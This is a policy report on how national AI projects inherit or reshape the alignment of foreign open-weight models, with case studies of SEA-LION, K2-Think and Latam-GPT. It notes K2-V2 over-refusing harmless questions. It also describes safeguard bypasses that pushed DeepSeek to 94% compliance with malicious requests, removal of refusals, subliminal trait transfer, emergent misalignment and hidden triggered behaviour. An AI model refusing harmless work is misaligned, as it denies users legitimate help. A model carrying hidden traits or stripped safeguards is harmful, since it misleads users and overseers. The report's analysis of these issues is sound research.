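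Even narrow fine-tuning can leave easily detected traces inside a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the numbers a model computes while reading text before and after such fine-tuning, and the differences showed what the fine-tuning had been about. This could help a government audit a model, provided it also has a copy from before the fine-tuning.

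### Why preference training stays close to the start

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train the model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The pairs yield a reward, a score for any answer the model might give. A model trained only to maximise the reward could drift into strange answers that happen to score well, so the standard method also penalises distance from the starting model. As Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set it out, training maximises

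average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. The developer chooses β, and a high β makes it expensive to move. The best trade-off has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

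Suppose a foreign model gives answer A to a question 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent. The national developer prefers B, so it sets the reward at 1 for B and 0 for A, with β at 0.5. A's score is 0.9 × exp(0), or 0.9, and B's is 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. The fine-tuned model therefore gives B about 45 percent of the time (0.74 out of 1.64) and still gives A, the foreign model's usual answer, more often, although B always earns the higher reward.

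The result is very sensitive to β and to how often the starting model gave B:

| B's starting probability | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 69% |

An answer that the foreign developer has trained the model almost never to give is therefore hard to restore with a moderate reward. A low β would restore it, but would also leave the model freer to exploit mistakes in the reward.

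If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A country that rewards polite and accurate benefit letters is not rewarding one answer about Taiwan over another, so in theory the fine-tuned model keeps the foreign model's answers on Taiwan. Real training can depart from this because it stops before reaching the exact solution and changes weights that other answers also use.

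### Starting from raw or aligned weights

Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning, so it keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version. A country that does its own supervised fine-tuning first can therefore make the starting model in the formula different from the one the foreign developer released.

Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely determines a model's values. They started with four models that had only been pre-trained, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. At many points during later training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested subjects and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as support, neutral or oppose.

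The models' answers depended heavily on the examples used for fine-tuning. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the smaller Llama's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up the stances in them. Of the relevant answers, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

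Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed the models' stances much less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The better and worse answers in those datasets differ mainly in style, so the reward carries little information about values.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports evidence from much larger models. Raw versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, given only the supervised stage of their later training, behaved much like the finished products on tests of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models. If it does, a country starting from raw weights has a lot of freedom to shape the model's behaviour, but it must also supply the examples that make the model safe.

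Raw weights can still carry the developer's influence, because the developer chose the pre-training text. *Value Drifts* does not separate that influence from the effects of later training. In Qwen2.5, at least, much of the political sensitivity seems to come from later training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internal activations of the raw and aligned versions. After researchers trained the raw version to match the aligned one on harmless text, the two matched on almost everything except Chinese political topics. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. The same study found some sensitivity in an early raw DeepSeek model, so raw Chinese weights are not necessarily free of it.

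A project loses most of this freedom if it starts from an aligned version, which is tempting because it can already hold a conversation. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that over 2,800 new models were built on the aligned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in October and November 2025 alone. Their builders started with Alibaba's decisions about refusals and viewpoints already in the weights.

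### What is easily changed

Fine-tuning tends to quickly change behaviour that the new examples cover directly, as the WildChat result shows. It can change more general traits too. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the character they wanted, then on conversations that displayed it. The traits carried over to situations unlike those in the training. But Google was training its own model, and the traits presumably didn't conflict much with the model's earlier training.

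Preference training can also shift opinions if the pairs disagree about values. Bhatia and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to generate such pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. The outcome depended on the method:

- PPO, which uses the distance penalty described above, hardly changed the smaller Llama's stance on immigration.
- DPO, which learns straight from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support by 53 points when the pairs favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the pairs favoured opposition, it moved the model only part of the way.
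- SimPO, which has no starting model in its formula, raised support by 15 points.

The DPO result is close to what the worked example would suggest, since strengthening an existing tendency takes less reward than reversing one.

Some of a foreign service's behaviour isn't in the model's weights, so a ministry that runs the model itself doesn't inherit it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Moonshot's API blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer them. A ministry that runs Kimi K3 itself avoids that filter. It would also lose any safety filter that the developer runs on its own servers, such as the one Anthropic added to Fable.

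Documents supplied with a question can also change the answer. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions with and without internet access. Without it, the model's answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy closely followed the Chinese government's position. The online version gave balanced answers, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. The researchers think internet access explains the difference, though the developer, Moonshot, had also given the online version extra training. If they are right, a ministry could improve many answers by connecting the model to sources the ministry trusts, but the old tendencies would return whenever the search found nothing useful.

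### What survives

General ability usually survives fine-tuning, which is the reason to build on foreign weights. Bhatia and colleagues saw no decline on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after fine-tuning.

Unwanted older behaviour can also persist. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have an elasticity that pulls them back towards their pre-training. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three successive copies of each, then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones and vice versa. In every comparison, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one left less error than the reverse.

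Sometimes the gap was tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The earlier copies' answers may also simply have been easier to predict. The experiment supports the idea of elasticity but doesn't show that it is strong.

The underlying theory predicts that when further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pre-training text is a million times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a million times as much as the fit to the pre-training text. That ratio depends on simplified assumptions about text, and the experiments don't test it directly. It is still plausible that further training weakens alignment more than it weakens what the model learned in pre-training, and this would apply to a national developer's alignment as much as to a foreign one's.

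Chinese political content is the best-studied example of inherited values, because Beijing's positions are explicit enough to test for. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The absolute rates were low. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

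Language made an even bigger difference with Kimi K2 Thinking. On a later and larger set of questions, CAISI found the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A country that tests a Chinese base model only in English could miss most of this agreement.

CAISI is hardly neutral, since its department promotes American AI and issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But European assessments also found political content in Chinese models. According to CEPA, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek's answers about Estonian security hid key information and included propaganda.

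Newer models still differ sharply. *InfoOps Bench* compares how often 19 models comply with harmless political requests and with requests involving criticism of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests but only 18 percent of those involving criticism of China. Compliance dropped by 64 points for Kimi K3, 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and less than 10 for ten of the models.

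A low refusal rate can also give false reassurance. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers models that answer questions about pictures. Two older Chinese models refused 9 and 11 percent of prompts, but the newest, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused 0.1 percent, less than any of the non-Chinese models. As the title suggests, the newer models tend to answer with a state-aligned framing instead.

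Removing refusals has the same limitation. Soon after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, developers released altered versions of its models that no longer refused sensitive questions. Colville and colleagues report that these versions often answered with the Chinese government's account of events. The weights seem to encode the refusals and the viewpoint at least partly separately.

The same researchers tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese bases, and found that none of the models was completely free of official narratives. A Japanese company's model built on Qwen2.5 named Alibaba Cloud as its developer and described itself as leaning towards Beijing's position on Xinjiang. A Malaysian model built on DeepSeek V3 gave a balanced history of Taiwan in English, but when the question contained a stray apostrophe, it answered that Taiwan had always belonged to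 China.

These cases are striking, but the study doesn't measure how common they are. The researchers asked each question three times, and a model's answers vary between attempts, so chance could explain the apostrophe's effect. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found contrary evidence when it put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to two versions of DeepSeek R1. The public release gave unusual answers, but a version hosted by AWS did not. If AWS was running the same weights, its settings or instructions must have caused the difference.

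That audit measures how far a model departs from a group of mostly Western models, and it acknowledges that another group could give different results. A national model built on Llama would probably score as normal on such a test while reproducing an American company's views on religion or free speech. A government in Jakarta or Riyadh might consider those views just as foreign. There is much less evidence on inherited American values, which probably reflects who designs the tests more than how the models behave.

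Some governments also worry about behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which ordinary testing could easily miss. Semafor's reporter Albergotti (2026) notes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that nobody has produced solid evidence of deliberate backdoors in Chinese models. Methods for inspecting a model's internals are improving. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. The method looks for differences between two models without a list of suspected behaviours, so it could also find behaviour nobody had thought to test for.

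### What gets lost by accident

A developer can weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data made aligned models less safe. This is probably because fine-tuning changes weights that safety training relies on, and the new examples contain nothing that would preserve the model's refusals.

More safety training doesn't necessarily make safe behaviour more durable. Ji and colleagues trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on far fewer unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training scored best at first, but their scores then fell fastest. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training, but the largest model tested for this had only 7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues at the size of Kimi K3.

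Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can also make it misaligned in general, as happened in the experiments that *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) builds on. A national project is unlikely to train on such examples deliberately, but it could collect some by mistake, and a test of the intended task might not reveal the harm.

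Fine-tuning may make a model refuse less often even when the training data are just numbers. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on number sequences from another copy that had been instructed to favour a certain politician. The model declined to name a favourite politician 20 to 25 percent of the time before fine-tuning, and less often afterwards. A government might welcome this change, but it would want to know about it.

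How much safety a project can lose depends on the base model. When CAISI used a common technique to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3's cyberattack skills, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A ministry that builds on such a model would have to add protections that the developer never supplied.

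### Distillation: inheriting behaviour without the weights

A model built from scratch can also pick up a foreign model's behaviour if its developer trains it on that model's answers. A rule like South Korea's, which requires developers to train weights from scratch, doesn't prevent this.

GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides, and in the WildChat experiment the Llama model became more neutral after training on its conversations, even though Meta had pre-trained Llama separately. A student model can learn a view that its teacher's answers express openly, just as it learns any other pattern in the text.

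A student model is less likely to pick up its teacher model's political bias when the training data is about something else. CTGT, a San Francisco company, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to write finance training data for a student model, then tested the student on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one similar control. DeepSeek refused to answer many of the sensitive questions or whitewashed its answers, but the student did not. cgorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the company's announcement, identifies the student as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and reports that its political behaviour did not change.

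CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits from reassuring customers, and it tested only one pair of models. But V4 Flash had the largest drop of any model in *InfoOps Bench*, so using it as the teacher was a demanding test. The result also supports the idea that the base model matters more than the teacher when the training material isn't political. A country that repeated the experiment would end up with a model that keeps OpenAI's views rather than adopting Beijing's.

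Distillation from DeepSeek R1 itself seems to have had a different result. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that R1's censorship-like behaviour carried over to models distilled from it. Those models were trained on a general set of R1's answers, and some probably also had a Chinese base model, so the two results needn't conflict.

A model can also pick up traits through a hidden route called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

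The effect can be very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with politicians, a Qwen student model answered "Donald Trump" about 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. But one of Mistral's models showed almost no effect, and a few animals became less popular after training meant to favour them.

Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by shared starting weights. Two copies of a model encode their habits in the same places, so adjusting the student to produce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other habits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with families of small models that differ in only one or two respects. They counted the runs in which a student named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any comparison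 student did, and measured the rise in those runs:

| What teacher and student share | Runs beating every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of pre-training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

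The hidden effect can occur without shared weights, but it is usually much stronger with them. A project that fine-tunes Qwen on text written by Qwen is in the first row. One that trains its own model from scratch and uses Qwen as a teacher is closer to the last row, where the effect is usually small, though one run reached 61 points. The models tested had only 160 million parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to a national model.

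Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, in a much smaller model.

The instructions that accompany a question also matter. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50 percent of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when given none. An auditor who changed the instructions could easily conclude that nothing had transferred.

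Filtering the teacher's text is an incomplete defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which hidden traits passed through faithful paraphrases and even through text that contradicted them. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples of ordinary unwanted behaviour from Gemini's training data often worked surprisingly badly.

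*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds hidden transfer from teacher to student in all eight new tasks it tests, and presents a method that detects and prevents it without making the student worse at the task. Its experiments used teachers and students built from the same Qwen model, the case where the effect is strongest.

Distillation also makes a model's nationality hard to determine. Mahmood told a US House committee in written testimony that in February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by training on their outputs. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making that accusation, but if it is true, a country that builds on a Chinese model to avoid depending on American labs may still get some of those labs' alignment choices.

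## Can a country that builds on foreign weights set and keep its own alignment?

A country can change much of how a foreign model behaves with little computing power. But the national projects that have published their methods have worked mostly on language and reasoning, and have used foreign models to generate many of the training answers that shape their models' values and refusals. They also have to repeat the work whenever they move to a new base model.

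### Whose weights do national projects use?

Three-fifths of the foreign bases that national projects disclose are American, CNAS found in August 2026. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, gives exact counts for January, when 23 projects had disclosed 36 uses of an existing model:

| Model family | Developer | Uses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Meta | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral | 7 | 19% |
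| Gemma | Google | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI | 3 | 8% |

Llama was still first in August, with Mistral and Gemma tied for second. Mistral's growth had stalled, and in the January count no project had chosen it since Poland's PLLuM in February 2025. Alibaba's Qwen gained one new project in each quarter of 2025, and by August 2026 projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates were using it. Chavez calculates that at that pace, Chinese weights could underlie about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027, unless Alibaba stops releasing the weights of more of its models before then.

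A government's alliances don't always predict which base model it chooses. The UAE released K2-Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen, a few months after announcing the Stargate campus with American companies. Taiwan did choose an American base, Meta's Llama, for TAIDE, its counterweight to Chinese models. TAIDE therefore started from Meta's decisions about politics instead of Alibaba's.

### Singapore: four suppliers for one model family

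AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, adapts models for South-East Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. Recent versions have used weights from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia.

Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built version 3 of *SEA-LION* from small Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models. They continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, 55 percent in Southeast Asian languages and the rest in English and code. They then fine-tuned on about 9.5 million mostly English examples of reasoning, mathematics and code, followed by 7.3 million examples chosen mainly for the region's languages. Gemma and Qwen models wrote 5 million of the examples in that second set. The final step was preference training.

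Continued pre-training had weakened the Llama version's ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the team merged the model with Meta's original aligned Llama and two other Llama-based models, roughly by averaging their weights. The Indonesian score for following instructions rose from 81.9 to 87.6, but the Tamil language score fell from 46.6 to 35.4, and later steps recovered only part of the loss. The merge probably also brought back Meta's refusals and viewpoints, but Ng and colleagues tested language, reasoning and conversation, so we can't tell from their results.

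Version 4 uses newer base models. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), AI Singapore trained Gemma 3 on about 500 billion further tokens and Qwen 3 on about 100 billion.

AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the two latest SEA-LION models, which have 30 billion and 120 billion parameters and are built on raw weights from Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Starting from raw weights gave the team a good opportunity to set the models' alignment itself, but the team left much of that work to Nvidia's models. In the main training method, SEA-LION writes an answer, a much larger Nvidia model supplies its own probabilities for each token, and training moves SEA-LION's probabilities towards them. The team mixed this with fine-tuning on its own regional examples. Where those examples conflict with the Nvidia model, the two kinds of training push SEA-LION towards different answers, and nobody has measured which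 has more influence on questions about values. Finally, the team merged the results with Nvidia's finished models.

The team tested both models on SEA-HELM, its own benchmark, which native speakers helped to design. The culture tests ask about local customs and things, and the safety test asks whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate requests and answers. These are the scores for the larger model, where zero means no better than guessing:

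| Language | Culture: Nvidia's model | Culture: SEA-LION | Safety: Nvidia's model | Safety: SEA-LION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burmese | 0 | 37.7 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 | 0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

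The adaptation clearly taught the model about local culture. It improved safety greatly in Tamil but reduced it in Filipino and Indonesian. Even a model that recognises an inappropriate request may still answer it.

### The UAE: replacing Qwen with a home-made base

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university. The team started from the base version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so they could fairly test their own method. This choice also made political sense, since much of Qwen2.5's sensitivity about China seems to come from later training.

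The K2-Think team fine-tuned Qwen on a public collection of worked solutions and conversations, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check. Cheng and colleagues say this is simpler and cheaper than training on human preferences. But their method has no stage for setting Emirati values, so K2-Think's answers on subjects such as disputed borders came from Qwen's pre-training and from the people or models that wrote the public collection. For each question, one outside model also drafts a plan for the answer, and another picks the best of three answers.

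On publicly available safety benchmarks, K2-Think averaged 0.75 out of 1. It did well at refusing openly harmful requests but scored only 0.47 on refusing to help with cyberattacks. The tests covered dangerous content, long conversations, data protection and jailbreaks, but not local values.

Four months later the university dropped Qwen. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) announces a successor to K2-Think built on K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that the university had trained from scratch, and calls the result "100% sovereign". The team reused most of its training method and expanded its problem set. K2-V2 had nearly matched the old K2-Think before this extra training, so dropping Qwen sacrificed little capability. But the university had to pre-train K2-V2 on about 12 trillion tokens, not many fewer than Switzerland used for Apertus.

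### Latin America: still on a 2024 base

Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates Latam-GPT, which involves more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. The team continued pre-training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 230 billion words from the region, then fine-tuned it. CENIA says the fine-tuning aimed to improve instruction-following, conversation, usefulness and performance on regional tasks, but doesn't list refusals or political viewpoints among its aims. Gabriela Arriagada, who heads the project's ethics team, told WINK News that incorporating Latin American culture means taking charge of the data that represents it and finding where other models fail.

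CENIA released the weights in June 2026 without benchmark results, so Araujo (2026), in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, ran the tests independently:

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and reasoning in Spanish | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics in Spanish | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

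Araujo credits the regional text for Latam-GPT's lead on culture and thinks the newer models were never trained on the relevant facts. But the unmodified Llama, which was not trained on CENIA's text, also beat the newer models, by more than six points, perhaps because it is larger. The fairest measure of what CENIA's training added is Latam-GPT's gain over Llama, which is only 1.9 points on a benchmark from the same project.

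The large loss in general ability was avoidable. The Gemma-based model in version 3 of SEA-LION, which kept a quarter of its added text in English, scored 35.4 on a set of English tests, against 28.9 for Google's own aligned version of Gemma. The problem with Latam-GPT's base model is harder to fix. By the time CENIA released the weights, models less than half the size far outperformed Latam-GPT on everything except local culture, and Meta's newest model was closed.

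### How much control does each method give?

| Method | What the country can decide | What mostly stays foreign | Computing for one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and filters | Tone, blocked topics, which documents the model consults | Everything in the weights | No training |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals and answers on subjects the examples cover | Knowledge, and answers on other subjects | $1,500 to $8,000 for SEA-LION |
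| Long continued pre-training | Which languages and places the model knows well | The tokeniser and the original training text | $5,000 to $46,000 for SEA-LION |
| Training from scratch | All the data and every stage of training | Whatever enters through web text and other models' answers | $9 million to $18 million for Apertus's final run |

The SEA-LION cost figures are the chip-hours in its technical reports multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They cover models with between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters and exclude failed experiments and salaries. Latam-GPT's first version cost more, about $550,000 according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

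Some estimates make training from scratch look almost as cheap. Florez (2026), in *LatamGPT*, estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 39 days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost less than $400,000. To meet that schedule, each chip would have to perform nearly 2 quadrillion calculations a second nonstop, about its advertised maximum in low-precision arithmetic. Real training runs are several times slower, and Apertus used more than seven times as much text.

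Prompts are the quickest way to change a model's behaviour, but they are also the easiest to bypass, and the model falls back on its training in cases they don't cover. Continued pre-training changes the model much more deeply, but it is a clumsy way to set values. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of regional text learns about the region, but not which requests to refuse. It may also forget some of its earlier training, as SEA-LION's Llama version did, and then it needs fine-tuning anyway.

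Fine-tuning is therefore the best value for a government that cares about alignment, since the examples used at this stage largely determine a model's stances. Deciding what those examples should contain is the expensive part. If officials and outside experts spent half an hour on each of 10,000 examples at $40 an hour, writing them would cost $200,000, at least 25 times the computing cost of one of SEA-LION's fine-tuning runs. A foreign model could write the answers for almost nothing, but they would reflect its developer's choices.

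### What does it cost to change base?

Both training stages for the larger SEA-LION v4.8 took roughly 8,700 chip-hours, which cost $13,000 to $26,000. A government could afford to repeat that several times a year. Testing and repairs take longer because each base model has its own weaknesses. Forty-one people contributed to v4.8.

The move to Nvidia's Nemotron also gave SEA-LION a tokeniser that splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. A Tamil document therefore takes up about five times as much of the model's context window and costs about five times as much to process at the same price per token. *SEA-LION-v4.8* warns that this may also limit what further training can achieve in these languages. AI Singapore kept the tokeniser because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained.

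The technical report compares v4.8 only with Nvidia's models. This shows that the adaptation worked, but not whether v4.8 serves Tamil speakers better than the versions built on Gemma and Qwen. A government that wants to keep its alignment when it changes base models needs a comparison between versions built on different bases.

Much of the work carries over to a new base model. AI Singapore used SEA-Instruct, its collection of regional examples, for version 3 and an updated release for version 4.8. Of the version 3 paper's 31 authors, 21 also worked on version 4.8. The UAE team used the same problem set on Qwen and then on its own base model. Araujo argues that Latin America's data and tests will outlast any weights, and suggests using document search to supply the data to whichever model is best, rather than training another national model. That would work well for facts about Peruvian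 food, but it would give a government less say over how the model weighs those facts or what it refuses to discuss.

Competition between suppliers also helps. SEA-LION's history shows that a project can leave Meta, Google or Alibaba when another company offers something better. Some of the available models come from outside the United States and China. Portugal's *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on the European EuroLLM-9B. The Portuguese team reran the last phase of EuroLLM's pre-training with more code and longer documents. Of the 50 national language-model projects in Chavez's count, 43 release their weights or plan to, so countries could also build on one another's models.

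Chatham House, a London think tank, considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but still a possible source of dependence. That seems right, because no single company can make AI Singapore keep building SEA-LION on its weights, but AI Singapore still needs someone to keep publishing good open weights.

### Does training from scratch give more control?

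K2-V2 is a good test because MBZUAI published the model's data and methods in unusual detail. The university chose the text, trained its own tokeniser for English and Arabic, and ran every stage, but foreign models generated much of the training data.

According to the technical report *K2-V2* (2025), a small Mistral model added questions and answers to web pages in the pre-training text. In the middle of training, K2-V2 learned from solutions written by Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. For fine-tuning, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the answers. Some of its answers contained phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT", which the team had to filter out. Qwen and gpt-oss also produced the examples that taught K2-V2 to identify itself as K2-V2.

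The university did curate all of this, but most of the fine-tuning answers come from an American company's model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of being "100% sovereign". A simple search for the word "ChatGPT" can't detect where those answers reflect OpenAI's judgement about when to refuse a question.

The web text isn't especially Emirati either. K2-V2's data include about 3.5 trillion words of English web pages and 203 billion words of Arabic, a ratio of 17 to 1. The base model scored 65.5 on an Arabic test of general knowledge, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5 scored 74.1. An Emirati ministry that mainly wanted good Arabic would have done better with the Chinese model.

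For K2-V2's safety training, the team drew questions from four public collections and added disguised versions, some in Morse code. K2-V2 gave the desired response in 86 percent of its safety tests and did better than the Qwen-based K2-Think. The dedicated safety examples, which K2-Think's training didn't include, probably explain the difference better than the change of base model. K2-V2 also refused far too many harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python program, and scored 0.11 out of 1 on them. MBZUAI says K2 Think V2 has fixed the problem, but its announcement gives no score.

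Even so, because the university trained K2-V2 from scratch, its engineers can search the training data for the cause of any unwelcome pattern they find in the model, remove it and train again with a different teacher. That isn't possible with SEA-LION or Latam-GPT. CENIA, for example, can't search Meta's pre-training text. Publishing the data also helps other countries, because a team that adapts K2-V2 can mix in some of the original text so that the model forgets less.

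### Whose values would a national model have?

Most of the evaluations above measure language, local knowledge or general safety, and none tests whether a model's moral and political answers match those of the people it serves. A government could test this by putting questions from a national survey to the adapted model, the foreign base and a leading commercial model, then comparing each one's answers with the public's. It would need to compare them with minorities' answers as well as the whole population's, because a model that always agrees with the majority could be a poor adviser to everyone else.

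A government may also want different answers from the ones its citizens would choose. Chatham House suggests that national models could build public trust in AI, but that depends on whether people trust their own government more than they trust Google. In Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, people might disagree about whether a model that refuses to discuss the monarchy is culturally appropriate or censored. A dissident could be safer using a model with a foreign company's default alignment.

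How a project is run makes some difference. Institutions in several countries share the work on Latam-GPT, so no single government can easily dictate its views. Open weights let outsiders look for political bias, and most national projects publish their weights. Chavez lists three projects as clearly closed. Two of them, in Oman and Vietnam, are for government work, so citizens there may have to live with decisions made using a model they can't examine.

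Published weights don't include the prompts and filters that a ministry adds to its service, though. These are the cheapest controls and the easiest to change after an election or a coup. A government that wanted citizens to trust its model could publish these prompts and filters, along with the fine-tuning examples, and let independent researchers test the service as the public uses it.

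## How did earlier latecomers escape dependence on foreign technology?

Countries tried to catch up with a few foreign suppliers long before sovereign AI. South Korea once imported nearly all its steel, Taiwan assembled electronics with foreign chips, and European airlines bought most of their large jets from American companies. South Korea, Taiwan and Europe now have world-class producers of steel, chips and large jets respectively, all of which started with a lot of state help. Economists still argue about how much that help achieved and whether it was worth the money.

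### When is a young industry worth supporting?

If a foreign company sells steel more cheaply than anyone at home can make it, the standard advice is to buy the steel and make something else. The infant-industry argument is an old exception to this advice. A new industry's costs may be high only because it is new, and temporary help could let it survive until it can compete.

The main reason to expect costs to fall is learning by doing. A Macmillan economics textbook describes a firm that lowers its future costs by producing more today. Suppose a steelmaker's costs start 50 percent above the world price and fall by 20 percent each time its total past output doubles. Its costs will match the world price once that total reaches about 3.5 times its starting level. But few customers will pay 50 percent extra in the meantime.

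Learning alone doesn't justify a subsidy, because a firm that expects big profits later could borrow to cover its early losses. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) describes two exceptions: banks may not lend enough, or what the firm learns may spread to other firms, for example when trained engineers leave for a rival. In the second case, the firm pays for knowledge that its competitors use, so it invests less than would be best for the country.

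Some investments are also profitable only if others are made at the same time. A shipyard needs cheap steel and a steel mill needs customers such as shipyards, so each investor may wait for the other. A government can solve this by financing both, but it will waste money on both if it has misjudged them.

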